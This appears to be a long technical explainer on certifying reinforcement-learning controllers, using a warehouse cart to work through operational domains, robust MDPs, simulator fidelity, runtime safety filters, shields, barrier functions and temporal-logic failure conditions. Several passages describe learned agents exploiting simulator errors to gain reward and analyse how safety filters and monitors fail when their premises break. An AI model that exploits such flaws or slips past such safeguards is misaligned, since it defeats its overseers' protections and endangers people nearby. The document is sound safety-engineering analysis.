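4. For each row, decide whether the condition matters to the learned part, and convert it into quantities that this part receives. Then add sensor properties, and two columns for the distribution of each quantity and its source.
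5. Choose the inputs and the architecture of the learned part.

The method was tried on PYCASX, a research program that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. Its neural networks compress a very large table of precomputed advice. The networks don't learn by trial and error, as reinforcement-learning controllers do, but their developers must also describe where they will operate.

The altitude row illustrates the fourth step. The operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network for vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers the last 60 seconds before they come too close. Aircraft converging at the maximum rate close 10,000 feet in that time, so the ODD lists relative altitudes from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

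The same arithmetic works for the horizontal network. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 600 knots get 20 nautical miles closer in a minute, or about 122,000 feet, which is the maximum distance in the network's ODD. An inspector can redo these sums and see, for example, that permitting a climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute would require increasing the vertical range to 12,000 feet.

Some other entries are harder to accept. The table gives the pilot's reaction time as 0 seconds, in line with earlier research, and assumes that GPS has no error. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a system must account for the pilot's delay to advise early enough. Two aircraft converging at 10,000 feet per minute lose about 167 feet of separation for every second the pilot delays. Taken literally, a range of exactly zero also classes every human pilot as an outlier. The entry is still useful because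 it lets reviewers see the assumption and object to it.

The distribution column is mostly empty. Of the 16 rows for the vertical network, seven are constants and the other nine have no distribution. Werner and colleagues explain that developers can complete the column only after collecting the data. That order is reasonable, but the example doesn't yet meet the part of EASA's definition that matters most for judging whether the training was representative.

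In this format, leaving out a row for a condition means assuming that the condition has no effect on the system, and Werner and colleagues ask developers to validate those assumptions. If the cart's table has no row for grip, its developers have claimed, probably without noticing, that grip doesn't matter. Werner and colleagues give the example of an earlier ODD for the same kind of aircraft system, by the research consortium MLEAP. It has six parameters but none for the type of aircraft, so it would include encounters with helicopters.

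A more basic limitation is that each row is independent of the others. Every included value applies in combination with every other included value, so the format cannot express a condition such as "at most 1 m/s with a tall load". If the cart's table lists tall loads in one row and speeds of up to 2 m/s in another, it permits tall loads at 2 m/s, which the developers wanted to rule out. The format also cannot describe how conditions change over time. Werner and colleagues leave both problems to future extensions.

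### What an environment specification has to contain

To rebuild the simulator and repeat the tests, another team needs both the ODD and a description of how the simulated world runs. For the cart, a usable specification might contain the following.

| What to state | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Variables and units | Gap d (m), speed v (m/s), braking deceleration b (m/s²), load (kg) |
| Ranges | d from 0 to 10, v from 0 to 2, b from 0.8 to 1.2, load from 0 to 200 |
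| Combinations | With a load taller than 1 m, v is at most 1 |
| Observations | The agent receives d and v, with errors of up to 0.05 m and 0.02 m/s. It does not receive b or the load |
| Time step | 0.1 s |
| Delays | The gap reading is up to 0.1 s old, and the brakes respond within 0.05 s |
| Other actors | People walk at up to 1.5 m/s and may step out from between shelves |
| Faults | The distance sensor may drop out for up to 0.3 s |
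| Start of a run | Any gap and speed from which the cart can still stop |
| End of a run | Contact, or the cart at rest at its destination |

Several of these entries change when the cart must brake. At 2 m/s, the two delays together add 0.3 m to the distance it needs, and a sensor dropout can add another 0.6 m. A person walking towards the cart adds much more, covering 3 m in the 2 seconds the cart takes to brake over 2 m. The gap must therefore be 5 m when braking starts, compared with 2 m for a wall.

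A bad choice of when to end a run can remove a hazard from the records. Suppose the cart starts 5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the simulator ends each run after 2 seconds. If the agent never brakes, the cart will be 1 m from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s when the run ends. The cart is already in H-1, but the log contains no contact. If the developers train with the same cut-off, the agent may never experience the consequences of failing to brake.

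To find entries that are missing altogether, a developer can use a list of questions from Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 72 studies published between 2017 and 2022. Some of their eleven questions concern the task. What is the agent's goal, what stands in its way while it learns, and what still stands in its way once it has learned? Which situations must it avoid at all costs, and do these matter more than the goal? Others bear directly on the environment:

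- Are there other actors, and should the agent protect them or plan around them?
- Can the agent change its surroundings in a way that later helps or hinders it?
- Could its sensors or its actuators be imprecise?
- Will the initial and final conditions ever be different?

Asking the last question would have identified the case where the cart starts half a metre from a shelf. The question about changes to the surroundings reveals a gap in the table above. If a box falls off the cart, it stays in the aisle as an obstacle for the next delivery. Most simulators clear the aisle when a new run begins, so the agent never encounters boxes it dropped in earlier runs.

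Villalobos-Arias and colleagues offer the questions as a suggestion and admit that they don't yet have a sound method for applying them. Their survey gives some reason to ask them. Of the 178 sources of risk they counted in the 72 studies, only 16 came from other actors, six were random starting states, and two were agents that couldn't observe the full state. They found none in which the bad outcome followed an action with a probability below 1%, although they couldn't determine the frequency in 35 cases. Researchers mostly modelled dangers that are certain or likely once the agent takes the wrong action, but a certifier also has to consider rarer ones.

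### Models with a range in place of a number

An ordinary MDP needs one transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for each successor, but the entry "b from 0.8 to 1.2" gives only a range, so the developers don't know which value of b to use. They could pick the middle of the range, but the agent would then be right only for an average cart.

An interval MDP replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound, under the condition that the probabilities of all successors still add up to 1. A robust MDP is more general. It assigns each state and action a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions, which may have any shape. In both cases the developers can calculate the value of the best policy in the worst case:

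V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The sum runs over all successors s′. The agent chooses the action with the best result, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the distribution that is worst for the agent. A computer starts from any guess for V and applies the formula to every state repeatedly until the values converge, which they always do when γ is below 1.

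For an interval MDP, the opponent's choice is easy to compute. For example, after a braking command the cart might stop clear of the wall with a probability of 0.95 to 0.99, touch it gently with 0.01 to 0.04, and hit it hard with 0 to 0.02. The opponent first assigns each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.96, and then distributes the remaining 0.04, starting with the worst outcome. The hard impact gets 0.02, its maximum, and the gentle contact gets the other 0.02. The worst case is a probability of 0.02 for a hard impact, 0.03 for a gentle one and 0.95 for a clear stop.

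A certifier who examines a frozen policy π has no action left to choose, and usually wants a probability of failure rather than a reward. The corresponding formula is

F(s) = max over p in 𝒫(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) F(s′),

with F = 1 in every state where the failure condition holds and F = 0 where the run has ended safely. The calculation starts from F = 0 everywhere else.

For the cart, each value of b gives one successor with certainty, so the opponent chooses b. If the cart is 2.4 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, braking at b = 1 m/s² stops it in 2 m, with 0.4 m to spare. After one step of full braking, the gap is about 2.2 m whatever b is, but the speed may be anything from 1.88 to 1.92 m/s, and the higher speed is worse. The same holds at each later step, so in the worst case the cart brakes at 0.8 m/s² all the way and reaches the wall at √(2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2.4) = 0.4 m/s.

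The boundary of H-1 therefore moves from v²/2 to v²/1.6. Under full braking at 0.8 m/s², the difference between the gap and v²/1.6 stays constant from step to step, and with stronger brakes it grows, so a cart that begins to brake with enough room will keep enough room. At 2 m/s the boundary is 2.5 m. With the extra 0.2 m for one time step, the agent has to begin full braking when the gap falls below 2.7 m, up from 2.2 m.

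The drawback is that the cart drives more cautiously. A cart with good brakes, decelerating at 1.2 m/s², needs only 1.67 m to stop, so it will stop between 0.8 and 1 m short of the wall and then creep forward. This is probably acceptable in a warehouse. Where the loss of performance is larger, the developers have a reason to measure b more accurately and narrow the range.

The worst case can also be worse than anything that could happen, because the formula lets the opponent choose again at every state and step. Weak brakes are dangerous near a wall, and strong brakes are dangerous under a tall load, so the opponent may give the cart strong brakes in one part of a run and weak brakes in another. A real cart's brakes hardly change within a minute. Developers can avoid this problem by calculating the result separately for each fixed value of b, but they can then no longer use the convenient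 step-by-step formula to search for the best policy.

None of this helps if the range is wrong. The calculation holds only for b between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², but on the wet floor b is 0.5 m/s². An agent that starts braking at 2.7 m, as the worst case in that range requires, hits the wall at about 1.14 m/s.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no study in their survey that optimised for the worst case. They searched for "safe reinforcement learning" and phrases about risk, so they may have missed work labelled "robust". Even so, their finding suggests that a certifier shouldn't assume that an agent described as safe has allowed for an uncertain model.

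### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation is a simpler way to deal with uncertainty. The developers vary the simulator's parameters from run to run, for instance by drawing a new value of b between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s² each time, so the agent has to find a policy that works across the whole range. This requires no new mathematics and works with simulators far too complicated for a robust MDP.

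It gives a weaker result, though, because the agent normally maximises its average reward over the draws. Suppose one simulated cart in 200 has b = 0.8 and the rest have at least 0.9. If the agent brakes at 2.3 m, every cart stops in time except the one with b = 0.8. Under the rewards from the first example, training favours this late braking because contact happens in fewer than one run in 100.

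The simulator shows this as a contact rate of one in 200, but a real cart's brakes don't change at random between deliveries. A cart with b = 0.8 will hit the wall at about 0.57 m/s every time it approaches at full speed, while the other carts never touch it. Anyone working beside that cart therefore faces a much higher risk than the average.

The randomisation ranges are an implicit claim about the ODD. Drawing b from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s², for example, implies that the agent will meet brakes in that range. An assessor can compare the range with the declared ODD. If the ODD permits brakes worn down to 0.7 m/s², the agent has never trained with brakes that weak. If the range is wider than the ODD, the developers should be able to explain why.

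A very wide range isn't automatically safer. An agent that has to allow for b = 0.5 and can't tell a wet floor from a dry one must always begin braking at about 4.2 m. If that makes deliveries too slow, somebody will be tempted to reduce the penalty for contact.

The shape of the distribution also matters, as does how the parameters vary together. If the simulator draws braking, slope and sensor delay independently, all three fall in their worst tenth in only one run in a thousand on average. In reality, bad values may occur together more often, for example in a badly maintained warehouse. The drone tests varied wind on a fixed grid, which at least guarantees that each chosen condition occurs.

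### How wrong can the simulator be?

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (2026), Montana, Jacobs and colleagues from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce simulated a submarine reactor that had lost its coolant pump. The coolant can still circulate because hot liquid rises and cold liquid sinks, but the flow is hard to model and changes when the submarine tilts.

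The simplified loop has two legs, each with four heaters that stand in for the reactor's heat. The agent switches the heaters on and off. It receives the tilt angle and three successive temperatures from each leg, earns a point for every heater that is on, and is penalized if the temperature reaches the limit. To make the agent robust, the researchers added errors of up to 1 kelvin to the temperatures during training, calculated to leave it least certain what to do.

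After an initial transient, the trained agent kept the real temperature below the limit even with an error of 4 kelvin. With still larger errors, the temperature exceeded the limit. The agent's reward fell more slowly than that of an agent without the special training.

Montana and colleagues present this as robustness to modelling errors, which seems too generous because they altered the agent's thermometer readings but not the simulated physics. A 0.1 m error in the cart's gap reading shifts its stopping point by 0.1 m at any speed. If the agent takes b to be 1 m/s² when it is really 0.8, it underestimates the stopping distance by 0.5 m at 2 m/s but only 0.125 m at 1 m/s. Sensor errors of a fixed size can't reproduce this dependence on speed, so an agent may cope well with one kind of error and badly with the other.

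Another of their runs comes closer to the question. Partway through, they reduced the cooling capacity of a heat exchanger, which changed how the system behaves. The agent responded in the right direction by switching off more heaters. But this is only one fault in one demonstration, and a certifier would want a systematic series of tests that vary the fault, its size and the starting temperature.

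The same study shows how an assumption in a simulator can end up in a policy. The researchers approximated the agent with a decision tree, a set of readable if-then rules, which reproduced up to 97% of its choices. They found that the agent would turn on all the heaters if one leg were much hotter than the other. Such a gap never occurs in the simulator, because the modelled physics keeps the two temperatures close, so the agent was never penalised for the mistake.

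Montana and colleagues consider full heating in response to a temperature difference undesirable but arguably not a concern, since the physics prevents such a difference. That depends on whether the real loop matches the model. The agent takes over only after something has broken, and a second fault, such as a blockage in one leg, might make the temperatures diverge, in which case full heating would be the wrong response. An engineer could test whether this happens by adding the blockage to the simulator.

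Neither the cooling-loop study nor the drone study went beyond simulation. Checking whether a simulator is accurate enough requires comparing it with the real machine. For the cart, engineers might make twenty stops from 2 m/s and measure stopping distances between 1.9 and 2.3 m. Since the deceleration is b = v²/(2D) for a stopping distance D, these correspond to decelerations between 0.87 and 1.05 m/s². A simulator with b = 1 m/s² predicts 2 m every time. This is close to the average but 0.3 m too short for the longest stop, which is the one that matters near a wall.

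The range from 0.8 to 1.2 covers all twenty measurements with some margin, but it applies only to the floors, loads and tyres in the test. The engineers should therefore test with the heaviest load and the most worn brakes that the ODD permits. Twenty stops with an empty cart would give a misleadingly narrow range.

Unlike ordinary simulation, training searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator, including errors in the agent's favour. Suppose the simulated brakes reach full force at once, while the real ones need 0.05 seconds after each release. An agent that happens to learn to tap the brakes loses no braking in the simulator, but on the real floor it loses 0.05 m/s with every tap, so after ten taps the cart is moving 0.5 m/s faster than predicted. The twenty test stops wouldn't reveal this, because a test driver presses the brake once and holds it. The engineers also need to replay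 the agent's own commands on a real cart, with a soft barrier in place of the wall, and compare the gap and speed with the simulator's at each step.

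## The action set: what the agent may do and what may overrule it

An agent can exploit an error in the simulated brakes only if it controls the brakes directly. If it can only set a target speed and an ordinary controller does the braking, it cannot tap the brakes. An assessor should therefore establish which commands the agent can issue before testing how it behaves.

### A grant of authority

In the MDP, the action set is just the symbol A. A certifier needs it as a list of powers, each with its limits:

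| What to state | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Actuators | Drive motor and service brake. The agent has no access to the steering or the emergency brake |
| Magnitude | Acceleration from −1 to 0.5 m/s², at speeds of up to 2 m/s |
| Rate | With a load taller than 1 m, a change of at most 0.2 m/s² per time step |
| Timing | One command every 0.1 s |
| No command | Full braking after two missed commands |

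A limit belongs on this list only if something outside the policy enforces it, because an agent that never commanded more than 0.5 m/s² in training may still do so later. The usual way to enforce a limit is clamping, which replaces any command outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it.

The last row is easy to forget. Suppose the agent's computer freezes while the cart is moving at 2 m/s. If the motor drive keeps repeating the last command, or treats a missing command as zero acceleration, the cart keeps moving until it hits the wall. If the brakes instead come on after two missed commands, the cart travels 0.4 m before braking starts and stops within another 2 m.

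Braking is a good default for a cart because it is safe when stationary, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on action filters, suggests a circling pattern for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

### Motors, set-points and advice

The same network can have very different amounts of control. It might drive the motor and brakes directly, pick a set-point (a target value) for a conventional controller, or recommend actions to a person.

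| The agent's output | Hazardous behaviour this makes less likely | Hazardous behaviour this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Motor and brake commands | None | Rapid switching between drive and brake, which can shift the load or overheat the brakes |
| A target speed | Rapid switching, if the speed controller smooths its output | The target drops in time, but the speed controller slows the cart too gently |
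| Advice to a driver | Any sudden action without a person's consent | The driver reacts late, follows bad advice or ignores good advice |

Suppose the speed controller always slows the cart at a comfortable 0.5 m/s². An agent that sets the target speed to zero 2.2 m from the wall, which would be early enough with full braking, now hits it at √(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.2), or about 1.34 m/s. If the agent can only warn a driver who takes one second to react, the warning must come 2 m before the point where an agent with its own brakes would start braking. Taking power away from the agent can therefore remove some hazards, but it also moves others into the speed controller or the driver's reaction time, where an analyst who examines only the network won't find them.

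### Masks and rate limits

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the policy gives braking a probability of 0.2, coasting 0.5 and accelerating 0.3, and the mask forbids accelerating, the software sets the 0.3 to zero and scales up the rest, to about 0.29 for braking and 0.71 for coasting. The mask can depend on the state, so near the wall it might leave only full braking.

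Rate limits restrict how fast a command may change. They are useful when a load tolerates hard braking but not a sudden jolt, but they also delay braking. With the limit of 0.2 m/s² per step, a cart coasting at 1 m/s reaches full braking in the fifth step and needs 0.69 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. The limit is meant to prevent H-2, the sliding load, but it makes H-1 more likely unless the agent starts to brake earlier.

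Both mechanisms need a rule for which commands are dangerous in which state. A person can write that rule by hand for a simple system, such as a cart and a wall, but for most machines it has to come from a model that predicts what happens next.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the agent with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. At every time step, the filter does the following:

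1. It predicts the state that the agent's command would produce one step later.
2. It checks whether that state is in the safe set, the states from which the backup controller can avoid the hazard indefinitely.
3. If so, it passes the command on. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's command.

For the cart, the backup is full braking and the safe set is every state outside H-1, where d ≥ v²/(2b).

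The filter keeps the cart in the safe set, however the agent chooses its commands. The cart starts in the safe set, and the filter accepts a command only if it leads to another safe state. Otherwise the filter applies full braking, which also keeps the cart in the safe set.

Suppose the gap is 2.5 m, the speed is 2 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². A speed limiter would hold the cart at 2 m/s, but it is safer to check the command without relying on the limiter. After one step the speed would be 2.05 m/s and the gap 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.0025, or about 2.30 m. On a dry floor with b = 1 m/s², the cart would need 2.05²/2, or about 2.10 m, to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the agent proposes the same acceleration again, accepting it would shrink the gap to 2.09 m and raise the stopping distance to 2.21 m, so the filter brakes instead and the cart stops about 0.2 m short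 of the wall.

On the wet floor, with b = 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 4 m to stop when the agent makes its first proposal but has only 2.5 m, so no filter can prevent the collision. A filter that uses the correct value of b brakes at once, and the cart hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.5), or about 1.22 m/s. A filter that still uses the dry value allows the acceleration first and brakes a step later, which raises the impact speed to about 1.38 m/s.

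Most machines have no formula as simple as v²/(2b), but the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way on F-16s, with a human pilot in the agent's place. If the simulated recovery would come too close to the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at almost 9 g and was diving towards the Arizona desert.

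Auto GCAS's designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. For instance, the system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up would itself be dangerous. One pilot suggested that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A filter also has an action set and needs its own hazard analysis.

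### Shields built from a logical specification

A set of safe positions and speeds doesn't capture rules about the order and timing of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automatically compute a filter from these rules, written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step").

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing it, the rule is

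G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

which means that whenever an open valve closes at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

The software turns the rules and the tank's limits into a game between the valve controller and the tank, with 602 states. It discards every state in which the controller has no action that is safe against all permitted flows. It then discards every state from which those flows could take the system into a discarded state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. The shield permits only actions that keep the system within the remaining states. It won't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, the most that the model counts as safe. It also opens the valve at low levels to keep at least 4 litres in the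 tank, because the level could fall by 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. The software calculates these thresholds automatically.

Such a shield can act as a mask, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. Checking afterwards suits a frozen policy, because the agent needn't have trained with the shield. The replacement may be the agent's next-best safe action or, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests, a fixed action such as braking.

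Training with the shield in place still helps. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training, because the latter may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. But developers who train with a shield must decide how to reward an agent when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options, which are to punish the unsafe proposal or to credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Under either option, the shield has to stay on after deployment.

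A filter that overrides the controller's actions can also cause problems if the controller keeps learning in service. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a conventional drone controller with a learned part that adds corrections and a filter that acts on the combined output. If the learner's target doesn't account for the filter's changes, they register as errors, and the learner makes larger corrections to offset them. Its parameters then grow until they reach their limits, which can make the aircraft less stable.

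Some recent shields limit the probability of a violation instead of guaranteeing that none will occur. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines an F-16 controller trained in simulation with a shield that checks short-range predictions against temporal-logic rules. The shield uses past prediction errors to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen level. For a complicated aircraft, this bound is easier to achieve than a guarantee, but it depends on new flights resembling the calibration data.

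### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. In a cart that means a jolt, and near the boundary the control may switch rapidly back and forth. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, one can use the distance to spare after a full stop,

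h = d − v²/(2b).

The filter limits how fast h may fall. For a system whose rate of change is f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command, the condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The term L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no command, L_g h times u is the effect of the command, and their sum is dh/dt. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all at the boundary.

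For the cart, L_f h is −v and L_g h is −v/b. With α(h) = kh, where k is a constant that the designer picks, the condition becomes

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one closest to the agent's. When acceleration is the only command, this is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. At h = 0 the limit is −b, full braking, which is always available.

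In the state from the earlier example, with a gap of 2.5 m, a speed of 2 m/s and b = 1, h is 0.5 m and the limit is 0.25k − 1. The agent's proposal of 0.5 m/s² passes if k is at least 6. With k = 1, the filter brakes at 0.75 m/s², although the cart has half a metre to spare. Both filters are provably safe in the model, but the one with the smaller k intervenes much earlier. The designer cannot avoid interventions by choosing a huge k, because the inequality assumes continuous correction, while the cart acts every 0.1 s. A k above about 10 would let the margin fall by more than its whole value within one step.

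The inequality has to hold for every value of b in the earlier range, 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². At b = 0.8, h is already zero in this state, so the filter commands full braking.

### Filters in flight

The most demanding recent test comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who put a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and uses the smallest safety margin along the way as h. It then mixes two commands:

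command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive.

λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the backup takes over. The constant β determines how late this shift happens.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a virtual fence and exceed a limit of 4 g. The aircraft stayed between the altitude limits and did not cross the fence, even after minutes of these attempts.

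Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but their plots show that the aircraft exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limits, but the aircraft overshot them because its real response is more complicated than the simple delay in the filter's model. The team knows how to remove the overshoots, with an extra margin or a better model, but a certifier who had set a hard limit of 4 g would have to record a violation.

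The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary near the lower limit. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no rule to prevent this. None of these flights involved a learned agent. The filter's mathematics is the same for any source of commands, but ten minutes of a pilot following a test plan can't show which commands a network would produce over thousands of hours.

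*LeLaR* (2025) reports the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based controller for a satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. The learned controller has a much simpler safeguard, a "Safety Cage" that compares telemetry with preset limits and, if anything looks wrong, switches the agent off and leaves the satellite in a safe idle state. An aircraft near the ground has no safe idle state.

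### "The filter is verified, so the agent need not be"

This argument is attractive because nobody knows how to verify a large policy network line by line, whereas a filter can be small enough to verify. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the filter as a way to isolate the unverified parts of a system. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can change the agent without verifying the filter again, which would save a lot of work for a team that retrains its agent every month.

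The argument has four premises:

1. The world stays within the bounds of the filter's model.
2. The filter's estimate of the state is right, or wrong by no more than a known amount.
3. A safe backup action always exists.
4. The actuators do what the filter commands.

If all four premises hold, the system stays out of the hazard whatever action the agent proposes. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who objects has to dispute a premise or how far the conclusion applies.

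The wet floor breaks the premise that the model is correct, and so would a new pump that fills the hot-water tank at 3 litres per second. The shield would still open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limitation into their method. The game counts any behaviour of the world that the model excludes as a win for the controller, because the shield has to work only where the model is correct.

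The natural response is to widen the bounds. A filter that assumes b = 0.5 everywhere is safe on both floors, but the cart takes at least 4 seconds to cover the last 4 m to the wall, compared with 3 seconds for a filter that assumes a dry floor. The alternative is to detect when the floor has changed, which is a separate problem.

Errors in the state estimate also mean that the filter must brake earlier. For the cart specified earlier, a dry-floor filter must start braking at a gap of about 3.2 m instead of 2.2 m to allow for the worst permitted errors in gap and speed, the delays, one time step and a sensor dropout together. This larger gap is enough if the errors stay within the specification, but if a sensor fails altogether, the filter may have to shut down. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a false attitude reading could make it roll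 the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. That rule is sensible for a system with a pilot, but with an unverified agent at the controls it would remove the protection when it is most needed.

Allowing for position error in the filter doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. A barrier-function filter that used a worst-case position estimate brought no measurable improvement in safety. When the researchers instead gave the same estimate to the agent as its observation, near mid-air collisions fell by 90%. They explain that the filter looked only one step ahead, so it overrode avoidance manoeuvres that the agent had learned to carry out over many steps. A different barrier function might have worked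 better, but in this study most of the safety came from the agent, so a certifier would want evidence about it.

The premise that a safe action always exists can fail. The proof for the cart shows that a safe state leads only to other safe states, but it holds only if the wall stays where it is. If a person steps out 1.5 m ahead of a cart moving at 2 m/s, the cart is in H-1 even though the controller made no error. Backup actions can also conflict with other safety requirements, as when a cart with a tall load brakes fully or, in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft has to cross a virtual fence to avoid the ground. Designers can restrict the agent earlier. At 1.6 m/s, a cart on a dry floor can stop within 1.5 m even after losing one time step, provided the person stands still. This requires a speed limit 20% lower in every aisle where somebody might step out.

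The overshoots on the F-16 show that even a healthy machine can depart from its commands, and one with worn actuators can depart much further. In the cart example, the filter starts braking at 2.05 m/s with 2.30 m left. If the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.73 m/s. Extra margin helps with gradual wear, but if the brake fails completely, neither the agent nor the filter can stop the cart. The filter therefore needs a separate emergency brake to reduce the risk much.

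Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that a hand-written controller also depends on its model, sensors and brakes, and nobody rejects it because its brakes might fail. I find this a convincing defence of filters but a less convincing reason to ignore the agent, because the agent determines how often the filter is needed. If the filter fails in one of every 1,000 cases where it is needed, an agent that needs it ten times a day will face a failure every 100 days on average, while one that needs it once a month will face a failure about every 83 years. Training that credits unsafe proposals with the reward of their safe replacements could easily produce an agent that needs the filter often.

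The conclusion also covers only the hazards specified in the filter. The F-16's loss of speed was not among them, and Senczyszyn and colleagues note that shields handle emergent behaviour poorly when it was not anticipated during design. A filter can also cause H-3, the delivery that never arrives, if it repeatedly blocks the agent's attempts to drive forward.

Hobbs and colleagues present filters as added protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against using a filter where a simple controller would do the job, because the filter adds cost and parts that can fail. For the cart, a verified filter would justify much lighter scrutiny of how the agent approaches a wall. The developers would still have to count the filter's interventions, test the agent and filter together, and find out what the agent does when the filter is off.

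## Failure conditions: stating a hazard so that it can be checked

Counting a filter's interventions or a cart's collisions requires a rule for what to count. A program can't apply a rule like "The cart must not hit the wall" to a log. It needs a predicate, an expression over the logged variables that is either true or false at each moment.

### From a sentence to a predicate

The failure condition given earlier for the cart translates into "d ≤ 0 and v > 0". This predicate could miss nearly every collision in a real log. The log contains one reading every 0.1 s. Suppose one reading shows a gap of 0.03 m and a speed of 0.45 m/s. The cart hits the wall about 0.07 s later and stops immediately, so the next reading shows zero for both. Neither reading satisfies the predicate, because d is still positive in the first and v is already zero in the second.

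A better predicate tests for a greater loss of speed than the brakes can cause. Braking at up to 1.2 m/s² reduces speed by up to 0.12 m/s per step, and the permitted error of 0.02 m/s in each of two readings can add 0.04 m/s to the measured drop. The gap reading may be off by 0.05 m, so the program reports contact if the measured gap is at most 0.05 m and the measured speed has fallen by more than 0.16 m/s since the previous reading. Contact at up to about 0.2 m/s can still go unnoticed. Such an impact has about 1% of the energy of one at full speed, and the owner and the certifier have to decide whether to accept it.

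Some conditions also need a duration. A single reading above the brakes' temperature limit may be noise, so the predicate might require three such readings in a row. The same rule would be a mistake for contact, because an impact is over within one reading.

Finally, the condition needs a time horizon. If a delivery takes ten minutes, "once in 10,000 deliveries" permits six times as many collisions as "once in 10,000 hours".

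### Four common forms

| Form | Example for the cart | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | The gap is shorter than the stopping distance (H-1) | Whether d < v²/(2b) in any reading |
| Too much exposure | The brakes spend more than 5 s above their temperature limit in one delivery | The number of readings above the limit, times 0.1 s |
| A missed deadline | A person comes within 5 m, and the cart is still moving 3 s later | The speed in the 3 s after each such event |
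| A forbidden sequence | After an emergency stop, the cart moves before the supervisor has reset it | The order of the events |

All of these failure conditions except forbidden states depend on the past. An agent that receives only the current gap and speed can't determine how much of its allowed 5 s of exposure it has used, so it can't keep the rest for situations that require it.

### Temporal logic

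Engineers often write such conditions in signal temporal logic (STL). *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) traces STL back to linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events. Metric temporal logic added time limits, and STL added real-valued signals such as speed. Three formulas show how STL works. Each states a requirement, and the failure condition is its negation.

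G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ (d ≥ v²/(2b))

*At every moment of the next 600 seconds, the gap is at least as long as the stopping distance.*

G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ (person → F₍₀,₃₎ (v ≤ 0.02))

*Whenever a person is within 5 m, the cart comes to a standstill at some moment in the following 3 seconds.*

G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ (stopped → (v ≤ 0.02) U₍₀,₆₀₀₎ reset)

*Whenever the cart has come to rest after an emergency stop, it stays at rest until the supervisor resets it, which happens within 600 seconds.*

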